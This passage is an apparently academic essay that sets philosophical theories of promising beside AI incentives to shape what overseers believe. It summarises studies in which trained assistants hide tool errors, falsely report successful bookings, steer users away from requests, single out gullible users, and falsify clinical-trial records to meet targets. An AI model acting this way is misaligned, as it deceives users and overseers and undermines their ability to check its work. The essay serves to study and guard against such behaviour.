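The second rule gives the agent both opportunities. If the manager expected 90 conversions, an honest summary earns −30. But if the agent first remarks that old invoices are often unreadable, and her expectation drops to 50, the same summary earns 10. A finance director who talks down analysts' forecasts does much the same. Few developers would choose this rule on purpose, but an overseer might follow it without noticing if she rates pleasant surprises higher than good work she expected.

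The driver's guilt depends on what she thinks the passenger expects, so she can reduce it by fooling herself about those expectations. The agent gains nothing by misjudging what the manager believes, because its reward depends on the manager's actual beliefs.

### The path through the belief

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether an agent could gain by controlling a variable. The test uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A square marks the agent's decision, a diamond its utility (here, the reward), and circles everything else. An arrow into the square comes from something the agent knows when it decides.

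For the invoices, the diagram has two routes from the decision to the reward:

agent's decision → invoices converted → manager's belief → reward

agent's decision → summary → manager's belief → reward

The first route exists only if the manager has some evidence of the work itself, for example from opening a few of the files.

Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" with a thought experiment. Suppose the agent could make one decision for its effect on the manager's belief and another for its effects on everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on her belief if this freedom would change its expected reward, whichever optimal policy it was following. They prove that, for a given diagram, some set of probabilities and utilities produces such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to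 the utility. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't show whether a possible incentive exists in a particular case or how strong it is.

The driver's call at five has a path of this kind, through the passenger's expectation at six to her guilt. If her guilt depends instead on what he expected at noon, the path disappears, because a call at five can't change an expectation from five hours earlier. She would still be better off if he had expected less at noon. Everitt and colleagues call this "value of control" and distinguish it from the incentive because a variable can be worth controlling even when the agent can't influence it.

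A path through the overseer's belief isn't necessarily bad. Both routes in the invoice diagram pass through the manager's belief, and on the first the agent raises that belief by converting more invoices. The second route is the problem because it lets the agent raise the belief without doing the work.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system could gain by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The system then earns nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still earns a reward for choosing posts she would like. The remedy fails if the model has learned from clicks that earlier posts influenced, so they suggest training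 the model on posts offered one at a time.

### Overseers who see only part of the work

By 2024 companies commonly trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the people comparing outputs see only part of what the system did. Each evaluator then compares what she believes happened in the two cases, and the system learns to maximise how good its work looks to her.

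They define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value of the work exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error as the reverse. If the agent stays silent about the damaged invoices, the overestimation error is 40. They then prove a theorem for cases in which what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Take a system that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and compare it with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The first system must do at least one of two things:

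- It inflates deceptively, which means that it looks better than the second system and the evaluator overestimates it more on average.
- It overjustifies, which means that the evaluator underestimates it less but its work is truly worse.

Overjustification gives the evaluator more accurate information, but it can take time from more useful work. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but spends the whole hour proving how much work he has done. Similarly, a driver whose passenger doubts her could spend so long reassuring him that she sets out late. Scanlon ranks the promised act above peace of mind, which explains what is wrong with this.

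Two examples show when each failure occurs. In the first, an assistant installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who finds no message in the log can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried. If she is too trusting, the assistant learns to suppress the errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. The assistant learns to produce the log anyway if she is too suspicious.

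Lang and colleagues tested these examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. The ordinary method did not find the best behaviour in any of them. A method that took account of the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. Even a developer who knows exactly how an evaluator forms her beliefs may be unable to infer her values from her choices, because two different sets of values can lead to the same choices.

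The system would gain nothing by misleading the evaluator if she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how it behaved, because her estimates would be right on average, however little she saw. She would be like the passenger who understands his driver and trusts her promises only as much as they deserve. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

### A booking assistant trained on simulated users

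Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models and recorded what the models learned. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and collected new conversations.

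In one set of conversations, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it mostly stopped doing so. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it ignored the error and asked for more details. At other times it cast doubt on the trip, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

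The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming false successes and learned to steer users away from booking.

So the same training pressure produced both directions of influence. A false report of success makes the user more confident that the assistant has made the booking. A remark about the weather makes him want the booking less, and if he drops the request, the assistant no longer has a failure to report. The assistant has then obtained something like a release, as the driver could by lowering her passenger's hopes before asking him to release her from her promise. The user's decision isn't properly informed either, because he doesn't know that the booking has already failed.

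The ratings came within one or two exchanges, long before a real traveller would have reached the airport and found that he had no ticket. Later ratings would penalize the false report more than the remark about the weather, because a user who stays at home may never find out that the tool failed.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many simulated users would reward harmful answers. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged a destructive habit, and others gave bad ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged the habit only with them. A driver could similarly keep her word to most passengers and invent breakdowns only for the few who would believe any excuse.

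Adding safety examples did little to reduce this behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on general safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users rated answers, so their experiment can't measure how many real people would reward a false booking. It does show that a model given ordinary training learns to exploit such ratings when they exist. The researchers also cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

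### Targets and obstacles in newer models

The models in those experiments were small and are now old. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests newer agents by giving them a task, rules to follow and a numerical target that is hard to reach honestly. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. The model Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that these results were data-entry errors and overwrote all 25 with lower numbers.

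The 2026 version of the benchmark covers 12 models, with up to 80 runs for each. A panel of AI models judged how often each one deliberately broke the rules to reach its target:

| Model | Share of runs with deliberate violations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| Grok 4.20 | 63% |

Nine of the 12 models had rates of 25 per cent or more. When Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, the rate had risen in four product families and fallen in five. The companies have since released newer models, but the mixed trend gives no reason to assume the problem disappears as models improve.

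The clinical-trial case is less direct evidence about beliefs than the booking experiment. The agent changed the records so that a screening script would accept them, and a script has no beliefs. The doctors running the trial would end up with false beliefs, but the agent could have reached its target whatever they thought. The target was also part of the agent's instructions, and the benchmark didn't train the models on it.

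OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) provides a more direct example. It compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions.

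When a model reports the work it finished but doesn't mention a missing file, the user is likely to think it has done more than it has. The omissions may therefore come from training that rewards work for looking complete. But OpenAI also says the new models use fewer words on demanding tasks, and a model that has learned to be brief could leave out a missing file along with other details. The added instructions got the models to report obstacles more often, but that is consistent with either explanation.

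Whether such an omission counts as deception depends on the definition. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025), a survey of the research, proposes one that doesn't require the system to intend anything. A signal is deceptive if it leads somebody to form a belief that differs from the system's own, he acts reasonably on that belief, and his action benefits or could benefit the system. Under this definition, a report that doesn't mention the missing file is deceptive if it leads the user to approve the work and the approval earns the system a reward. The driver's honest call at five is not deceptive, although it also benefits her by changing what somebody believes. Making a system truthful would therefore remove only some of its opportunities to gain from the overseer's beliefs.

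### Questions the overseer can't check

One remedy would be to ask the agent what it knows. If the manager could get an honest answer to "How many invoices did you convert?", it wouldn't matter that she can't open the files. Researchers call the problem of getting such an answer eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use influence diagrams to study the problem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system itself considers it most probable. They contrast an honest system with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct.

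Suppose a developer trains a system to judge whether computer code works, and an engineer marks its answers. The engineer misses a subtle fault in five of the 100 training examples. An honest system that finds all the faults gets 95 marks, because the engineer marks five of its correct answers as wrong. An evaluation simulator, which gives the answers it predicts the engineer will mark as correct, gets 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system capable enough to do as well as possible in all circumstances will be an evaluation simulator.

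Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. Both systems get 100 marks, so the developer can't tell them apart by their marks. They behave differently later, on code whose faults the engineer can't see. The second theorem shows that if the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor any of the equally capable systems, training may produce the simulator.

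Harold has the same difficulty with the acquaintance who promised to keep his secret. He can't tell from the dinners he hears about whether she would also keep quiet in a distant city.

The second theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen. Honest answers might be simpler to learn than predictions of the engineer's answers, in which case a training method that favoured simple solutions would favour honesty. The theorem also concerns methods that judge a system only by its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might do better with feedback based on what they can learn about a system's internal workings. Still, the theorem shows that careful marking alone can't guarantee honesty.

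### Judging by the earlier standard

Another response is to judge the system's actions by the standard the person held before the system could influence her. In the invoice case, the firm could record the manager's expectation of 90 before the agent says anything. The remark about unreadable invoices would then not increase the agent's reward. This is like measuring the driver's guilt against the promisee's expectation at noon.

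*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this idea mathematically. The paper uses θ for a person's state of mind (her preferences, beliefs and emotions) and supposes that she would rate the same events differently in different states. A system can add up the ratings she gives at each moment in her current state, θₜ, or the ratings she would have given in her initial state, θ₀.

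In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a believer, and he then gives it 100 points for each one after that. The system is ahead from the third showing onwards. If it instead judges every showing by his original state of mind, it would lose 100 points each time, so it shows him none.

Unfortunately, the rule protects whatever state of mind the person starts in. If Bob already believes the theories when the system first interacts with him, it will keep him believing them, and if he begins to doubt them by himself, it will try to restore his belief. The passenger has a milder version of this problem. By six he might prefer to stay for dinner near the office, but a system that followed the wishes he had at noon would take him home anyway.

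The earlier standard can even give the system a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

They compare eight objectives. One of the others uses only the person's final judgment, which gives the system the most freedom to manipulate her. Another has the system plan only one step ahead, which rules out slow campaigns of influence but rewards misleading headlines, because the later loss of trust isn't counted. The most cautious allows a course of action only if, in every state of mind she could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets that standard. Carroll and colleagues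 conclude that all eight either permit influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical.

These objectives also don't remove the agent's incentive to stay silent about the damaged files. A firm can fix E beforehand, but not B, because B is supposed to depend on how the work went. With E fixed at 90, the agent earns −30 for an honest summary and 10 for one that omits the damage, so it still gains 40 by staying silent.

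### Ignoring effects that pass through the belief

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the agent's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The developer estimates how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action, and calculates the reward as if it had developed that way. The agent can still affect the delicate part, but doing so does not increase its reward.

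In their simplest illustration, a robot fetches an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way would earn 10, but someone is blocking the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

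The driver would behave similarly. Under a path-specific objective, she must count her passenger's expectation as it would have been without the call. Calling to make him forget the promise therefore doesn't reduce her guilt, and she drives unless driving would be worse for her than the guilt. But if he forgets on his own, his expectation would have disappeared without the call too, so she can stay home without guilt.

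It also gives her no reason to send a useful warning. Suppose driving would be too burdensome for her, so she will stay at home, and the passenger could still catch a bus if she told him she wasn't coming. A call would get him onto the bus only by changing what he believes. If her objective ignores all effects that come through his beliefs, it doesn't count the benefit of his catching the bus, so she doesn't call. A booking assistant with the same objective would have no reason to tell a user that the booking had failed, even if he could easily book elsewhere.

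For the invoice agent, the method fails in a different way. If the agent's work affects its reward only through the manager's belief, cutting that route leaves the agent with the same reward whatever it does. The firm needs a second route, such as a program that opens every converted file and counts the readable ones. The agent would then earn 60 whatever its summary said. That works for invoices, but it wouldn't help with the questions Friedl and colleagues have in mind, whose answers nobody can check.

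Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation of systems that recommend articles. They treated readers' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence readers' loyalty to the service, since a recommender may properly earn loyalty by doing a good job. The new objectives slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, and they had little effect on accuracy or loyalty. The simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence a belief is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to make the belief wrong.

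The method has other practical limits. Somebody has to make a moral decision about which beliefs count as delicate. The developer also has to estimate what a person would have believed if the system had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that states of mind are difficult to observe, and that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over several steps. A developer can rerun events with a different action only in a simulation, so they can't observe what the real manager would have believed.

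### Rewards and duties

The comparison with promising applies to what an agent can gain, but not to what it owes. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use, as a bed's purpose comes from the people who make it and sleep in it. A training reward is one way developers impose such ends. It makes some behaviour more likely, but that alone doesn't make the behaviour a duty.

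This changes what it means to find a loophole. When the driver makes the passenger expect nothing, philosophers can disagree about whether the driver still has to drive. Scanlon and Owens both think she does, and if they are right, she has only made her breach less unpleasant. When the invoice agent gets the manager to believe in 100 conversions under the first rule, there is no similar question about whether it has earned the reward, because the rule rewards the agent for her belief and the agent produced that belief. The firm can complain that it wanted converted invoices, but that is a complaint about the rule it wrote.

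The driver also acts from a motive, whereas a trained system need not want its reward or know that an overseer exists. In the booking experiment, the assistant produced varied replies, and training made the well-rated ones more frequent. This can favour false reports of success even if the assistant has no plan to deceive. An influence diagram shows what an optimal agent could gain, so a developer can use it to anticipate what training may favour, but not to determine what a particular system is trying to do.

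The overseer may not have received any promise. It may be a program, or a paid worker who rates an answer but will never use it. If the assistant falsely reports a booking, the traveller left without a ticket has the strongest complaint, whether or not he rated the conversation. He may have a claim against the company that offered the service, much as he would if a human clerk had misled him, and that claim doesn't depend on whether an AI system can make promises.

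Unlike a promisee, the overseer can also change the arrangement without the other party's agreement. An AI system's developer can raise the standard, change the reward or retrain the system. The passenger can release the driver from her promise to take him home, but he can't oblige her to take him to the coast unless she makes a new promise.

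## Rules that would remove the incentive, tested on the cases

A philosopher who finds a loophole in an expectation theory has to ask whether the theory described the driver's duty correctly. Nobody wrote that duty, so the philosopher can't replace it the way a developer can replace a reward that has a loophole. Philosophers have proposed, or could propose, at least six ways to restate the duty. A good one should keep the driver bound when she warns the passenger, when he doubts her and when he forgets, and should free her when he willingly lets her off. It can let her say at noon that she may change her mind, because he can then look for another lift.

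### Counting the expectation at noon

The smallest change is to make the driver owe the passenger what he expected when she promised at noon, whatever he comes to believe later. Neither a call at five nor a blow to his head then changes her duty. He can still willingly release her, because his expectation at noon allowed for that. The rule doesn't settle whether a release she got by lying counts, so it needs a separate account of valid consent.

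It mainly harms people who doubt the promisor. Suppose two colleagues each want a lift worth $10, and the driver can promise it to only one of them. One thinks there is a 90% chance she will come, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. Breaking her promise would cause her guilt equivalent to $9 if she made it to the first colleague, and $5 if she made it to the second. Driving costs her $6, so she would keep a promise to the first but break one to the second. If she suspects at noon that she won't feel like driving, she is better off promising the lift to the colleague who doubts her.

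Roth offers a way to narrow this gap. He argues that a promise binds only once the promisee accepts it, and that accepting it means, in part, intending that the promisor do what was promised. Some philosophers think nobody can intend something without believing it will happen. If they are right, everyone who sincerely accepts a promise also expects the promisor to keep it. But this seems to mean that the Profligate Pal's friend, who is sure he won't repay her, can't sincerely accept his promise, so he still isn't bound. Roth's rule also moves the relevant time from the offer to the acceptance. If the passenger says at noon that he will think about the offer and accepts it at one, the driver has an hour in which to mention the noise in her engine.

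Expectations can grow as well as shrink. A passenger who was doubtful at noon may see the driver filling her tank at three and turn down his colleague's offer. A rule based only on what he expected at noon leaves out his later increase in confidence.

### Counting what he was entitled to expect

A teacher can expect her pupils to do their homework while predicting that half of them won't. Expecting something of people in this sense means holding them to it. The driver might owe the passenger whatever the passenger was entitled to expect at noon, even if the passenger didn't expect it.

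In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Shiffrin (2007) describes promisees whom this rule would protect. She changes the Guilty Secret so that Harold is vain and anxious. He thinks his secret is so juicy that his friend Hedda is almost certain to repeat it, and he tells her so. Her promise to keep quiet still seems to bind her. In Shiffrin's version of the Profligate Pal, the lender believes that the Pal is sincere but hopeless, and tells him that the loan isn't charity and that she wants him to shape up and repay her.

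Scanlon appealed to reasons such as gratitude to explain why the Pal is bound, but gratitude can't explain why Hedda has to keep quiet. Shiffrin adds that most serious promises come with some other duty, such as kindness or gratitude, so the same kind of reply could explain away the promises that Scanlon's theory is meant to cover.

It is hard to say what entitles a promisee to expect performance. If his evidence does, the rule protects Harold, who has good reason to think Hedda discreet and should have been more confident than he was. It doesn't protect the Pal's friend, who has excellent evidence that she will never see her money, or the customers of the punctual plumber's son, who had heard only malicious rumour about him.

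Basing an entitlement on evidence also gives it to the wrong people. Roth describes someone who overhears a promise and knows the promisor is reliable. Someone at the next desk who hears the driver promise the lift has the same grounds as the passenger for predicting she will come. But he can't release her, and she doesn't wrong him if she stays at home.

The passenger's need for a lift can't be the basis either, because he needed one just as much before she spoke. The obvious remaining answer is that he is entitled to expect a lift because she promised him one. That gives the right result for Hedda, the Pal and the plumber's son, but his expectation no longer explains why she owes him the lift. He may hold her to it because she owes it to him, and she owes it because she promised.

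### Banning manipulation

An expectation theorist could instead make the driver's duty depend on what the passenger expects at six, and forbid the driver to tamper with that expectation. Scanlon's Principle M, which concerns manipulation, seems the natural source of such a ban.

M, as Lee quotes it, forbids getting someone to act by leading him to expect a return he won't get, if he stands to lose significantly. This covers one trick the driver could use. Suppose she says that if he lets her off tonight, she will drive him every day next week, and she doesn't mean it. She is using the false prospect of those lifts to get him to release her, so M forbids what she does if giving up tonight's lift for nothing would be a significant loss to him.

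M forbids raising a false hope in order to exploit it, so it doesn't cover the false breakdown. When the driver says that her car won't start, she offers the passenger nothing in return for his agreement. She is trying to convince him that he will get nothing from her, and so to destroy a hope that was true when she raised it.

Principle D, the duty of care, doesn't obviously fit either. It concerns false expectations about what the speaker will do. After hearing the story, the passenger correctly expects the driver to stay at home, and his false belief is about the car. Scanlon also recognises a general duty not to lie. The driver violates that duty by telling the breakdown story at five, but it doesn't by itself oblige her to drive at six.

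The theorist therefore has to add a new principle, perhaps that a promisor may not use deception, pressure or drugs to stop a promisee from expecting performance. This alone discourages the lie but doesn't keep the promise binding once the lie has worked. The driver spends $1 on a phone call to avoid a $6 drive, so she will lie unless her guilt about lying outweighs the $5 she saves. To keep her bound, the principle must add that a promisor who tampers with an expectation still owes whatever the promisee would have expected without the tampering. Path-specific objectives similarly calculate an AI system's reward as if the system had not influenced the belief.

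A ban on deceiving or pressing the passenger would still let the driver escape her duty by giving an honest warning. Suppose she rings at five and truthfully says that she would rather stay at home, and by six he no longer expects her. The theorist could extend the ban to any call that she makes in order to escape her duty, but then a driver who is going to stay at home anyway might keep quiet, and the passenger would miss his bus. It would be better to let her call and deny that the call frees her. But that gives up the idea that her duty depends on what he believes at six, which the ban was meant to preserve.

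The ban also does nothing for Harold after he falls off his ladder, since nobody manipulated him into forgetting.

### An accepted invitation to trust

Friedrich and Southwood first proposed their theory as an improvement on Scanlon's. They think a promisor makes the promisee an overture, which they compare to a gift. She acknowledges that the promised act matters to him and gives him licence to have faith in her character regarding that act. If he accepts, or perhaps if he just doesn't refuse, she owes it to him not to betray the trust she invited.

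This trust can be narrow. In one of their examples, a bitter ex-wife has lost all faith in her former husband's character but still trusts him to look after the children. However, the act must matter to the promisee, which is why a mafia boss who "promises" to make an informant regret talking has only threatened him.

The theory also distinguishes promises from useful information. Lena tells Keith that she is going to Sweden in May. Friedrich and Southwood say that she invites him to trust her knowledge of her plans, not her character. She can therefore change her mind without betraying him. Jacob, who reassured his father by describing his shin splints and his girlfriend, could make the same claim about what he told his father.

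A warning doesn't end the duty, because it only confirms that the promisor is about to let the promisee down. Forgetting doesn't seem to end it either, because the duty arises when the promisee accepts the invitation, and the theory doesn't require his trust to last until performance is due. Doubt is a harder case. Albert is bound because Berta agreed to give him one last chance, but Friedrich and Southwood accept that nobody can promise anything in a state of nature so nasty that there is no prospect of trust.

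Shaver (2020), in *Promises as Invitations to Trust*, objects that this repeats the main fault of expectation theories. If you promise to cut my lawn and I accept, you owe me a cut lawn even if I am incapable of trusting you. Encarnacion's pessimist would be incapable of trusting anybody. The trust theory does better than Principle F because ordinary disbelief prevents the duty under F, while only hopeless disbelief does so under the trust theory. Still, a promisor whose reputation is bad enough may escape the duty.

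In another of Shaver's cases, the passenger accepts the driver's promise but also books a taxi, just in case. He would get home whatever she did, but she would still have to come. This counts against explaining her duty by saying that he makes himself vulnerable when he trusts her and that she must not take advantage of this. Friedrich and Southwood can reply that he is still vulnerable to being let down, if not to being stranded. That seems right, but a person can be let down in this sense only if he already had some claim on the other person.

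Shaver also argues that the duty to honour an accepted invitation is as puzzling as the duty to keep a promise. A host who invites friends to dinner and then goes out that evening wrongs them, but explaining how his invitation bound him is no easier than explaining how a promise would have.

### A right to decide

Owens argues for his theory by asking what purpose promises would serve among decent people. Suppose the driver and the passenger each give proper weight to the other's interests. If she tells him she intends to drive, he can be fairly confident she will. If something comes up, she will take his disappointment into account, along with everything else that matters. A promise could make him surer of his lift only if it led her to give his expectation more weight than it deserves, and Owens sees no reason why morality should enable that. Yet decent people do make promises, and Owens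 doesn't think they would stop if they became more generous.

Owens concludes that promisees want something besides a reliable forecast. The passenger wants it to be up to him whether the driver has to come. Owens calls this an authority interest, and thinks people have it in their own choices too. A smoker who knows he will probably never give up still wants the choice to be his. When two people's plans depend on each other, each has reason to want some say over the other's. The passenger has no reason to wait at the office unless the driver is coming, so he wants the right to require her to come. He may give up some of his own freedom in return, and promises allow people to make this exchange.

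On this theory, a driver who could end her duty with a warning would still hold the decision she had given the passenger. He can release her, but he doesn't do so by doubting her or forgetting what she said. Her promise can bind her without raising any expectation in him. Owens leaves open whether promising could survive if people could hardly ever tell from a promise what to expect. He suggests that even then, someone might seek a promise because the promisor's regret and apologies would show respect for the promisee's right to decide.

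Friedrich and Southwood object with the case of Henry, who can't find a wife. He gives Indira, a renowned matchmaker, absolute authority to choose one for him. She tells him to marry Jessica, and he ignores her. Friedrich and Southwood accept that Indira may be angry and think him foolish, but they deny that he has wronged her. They think he would have wronged her if he had promised to marry whomever she chose. If they are right, a person can give somebody authority over what he does without taking on the kind of duty that a promise creates.

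Owens could answer that Henry gave Indira the job of choosing but kept the decision whether to follow her choice. The example stipulates that her authority was absolute, but if it really is now up to Indira whether Henry must marry Jessica, it is less obvious that he wrongs nobody by refusing. The answer also has a drawback, because it separates the authority that a promise gives from the authority that people give to matchmakers and other advisers. If "authority" just means the right to hold someone to what he said he would do, the theory amounts to little more than the claim that a promise gives the promisee the right that promises give. Owens's argument about decent people would then matter more than the word "authority", since it at least explains why anybody would want such a right.

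Not every promisee wants this authority. Scanlon imagines a daughter who accepts her mother's promise of a sewing machine only to avoid hurting her mother's feelings. Owens replies that promising exists because people want authority, but that once the practice exists, people can use it for other purposes.

Shiffrin defends a similar power on different grounds, by comparing promising with consent. A patient who agrees to an examination makes it permissible just by expressing her will, and few people find this mysterious. Someone who could never give consent could hardly have close relationships, because nobody could rightly touch her or enter her home. Shiffrin argues that to have close relationships on equal terms, people also need the power to bind themselves. She thinks it would be unduly harsh to deny this power to people with a record of breaking promises, because they could then never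 practise keeping them.

Under either version, the driver can avoid being bound only by openly refusing to commit herself or by getting a valid release from the passenger. She therefore still has a reason to press the passenger to release her, and the authority theory can limit that incentive only by specifying which releases are valid.

### A practice that binds first

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace keep Principle F but don't rely on it alone. Because of the circle they find in F, they think the passenger must first get his assurance from somewhere else.

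*Promises and Practices Revisited* (Kolodny and Wallace 2003) argues that the words "I promise" raise an expectation only because there is a social practice in which promisors tend to do what they say and promisees expect them to. The paper combines this with a general duty to do one's part in upholding just and beneficial practices. When the driver promises, the practice obliges her to come, even though the passenger has not yet formed any belief. He can see this, so he has a reason to expect her. F then applies and adds a duty that she owes to him.

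They need both halves. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity (2014)* presents the critics' charge that practice theories can explain why it is wrong to break the rules of a practice, but not why the promisor wrongs the promisee in a more personal way. Van Roojen points out that if the driver had merely taken advantage of the practice, everyone who helps uphold it would have an equal right to complain and to receive an apology. F is meant to explain why the passenger's complaint is special.

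Under the usual practice, a promise binds until the promisee releases the promisor, so a warning at five doesn't end it. But a community could have a custom under which a few hours' notice was enough, and the driver would then be free to call.

The two halves of the hybrid theory give different results for the Pal. He owes repayment because the practice requires it. But his friend never expected to be repaid, so F adds nothing. If he doesn't repay, he wrongs everyone who makes use of promises, and his friend has no more right to complain than a stranger. The hybrid theory therefore binds him, but only in the impersonal way that adding F was supposed to correct.

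Van Roojen also doubts that the practice could have started. When people made the earliest promises, there was no practice to bind them. They must have mistakenly thought they were bound, and kept their word often enough to create the custom that binds people now. He finds this story coherent but strange. The hybrid theory can't use F to explain how those early promises bound, because if F could do that by itself, the practice would be unnecessary. Shiffrin has a shorter answer to Kolodny and Wallace, which is that their circle never arises if a promise can bind without the promisee believing that the promisor will perform.

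### Whether these are still expectation theories

The ban on manipulation is the only rule under which the driver's duty still depends on what the passenger currently believes, and she can escape that duty by giving an honest warning. The other rules prevent this by tying her duty to something that happened at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the trust theory as an expectation theory, but on that theory Albert is bound because he made an overture and Berta accepted it. On the authority theory, the driver is bound because she gave away a decision. Liberman (2020) remarks that most theories base the duty on something contingent or external to the promise. The trust and authority theories come closer to basing it on the promise itself, as Liberman's own theory does.

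Lewinsohn considers a repair of this kind to Scanlon's theory, in which F applies only if the speaker leads the hearer to expect performance *by promising it*. He calls this "ultimate surrender" for the assurance theorist, because F would then require little more than that people keep their promises. The repair also makes the duty depend on the speaker declaring herself bound, which exposes it to Hume's objection that nobody can create a duty just by announcing one. The same is true of the rule about entitlement, if the promise is what entitles the passenger to expect his lift.

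An expectation theorist can reply that the reason for having a rule can differ from what the rule requires people to consider. A rule can require the driver to consider only what she said at noon, even though its purpose is to let passengers be confident. Van Roojen emphasises that on Scanlon's account all the reasons for keeping a promise arise when somebody makes it or afterwards, so the account needs no earlier history of promising. This defence explained why a warning can't release Harold's acquaintance.

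The defence can also cover promisees who doubt. Suppose the rule made an exception that released promisors when their promisees had doubts. A passenger who was fairly sure of his lift would then worry that the driver might notice his slight doubt and decide that she was free. That worry would increase his doubt and strengthen her excuse. A rule without the exception would give more assurance to promisees who are only fairly confident, as most are. So a concern for what promisees can believe may justify binding even the Pal, who assures nobody.

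This is the expectation theorist's best reply, but it is open to the charge of impersonality. The beliefs that justify the Pal's duty belong to other promisees. His friend gains no confidence from the rule, so it is hard to see why he should owe the money to her in particular. The theorist could say that she has her own reason to want a claim to repayment, whatever she expects. That is plausible, but it doesn't rely on her beliefs, and Owens and Shiffrin could say it too.

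More recent work suggests that beliefs still matter to some promises, whichever theory is right. Riedener and Schwind argue that a promisor communicates a reason to do the promised act for the promisee's sake. The promise turns this reason into a duty by strengthening it and excluding some of the reasons against acting on it. If the original reason fades, so does the duty. In their example, a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays, and her duty weakens as he goes deaf. They say this account is compatible with expectation theories, practice theories and theories on which promising is a moral power.

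The passenger was promised a lift because he needs to get home, and lowering his hopes doesn't change that. Other promises are about beliefs from the start. Suppose a traveller promises to ring his mother when he lands, so that she won't lie awake. If she has already seen that the plane has landed and has gone to bed, he seems free to let her sleep, because she has what the promise was for. But she would also be asleep if he had got his cousin to tell her the plane had landed while it was still in the air. The account can keep him bound in that case only if the promise was meant to let her know he was safe, and not just to calm her.

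The table applies each rule to the five routes. "Bound" means the promisor must still do what she promised. The release column covers cases where the promisee agrees willingly and knows the relevant facts. The prevention column covers cases where the promisor says openly at the start that she may change her mind.

| Rule | Warning | Release | Disbelief | Erasure | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
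| Expectation at noon | Bound | Free | Free | Bound | Free |
| Entitled expectation at noon, based on evidence | Bound | Free | Bound only if the doubt is unreasonable | Bound | Free |
| Expectation at six, with a ban on manipulation | Free | Free | Free | Bound only if she caused it by manipulation | Free |
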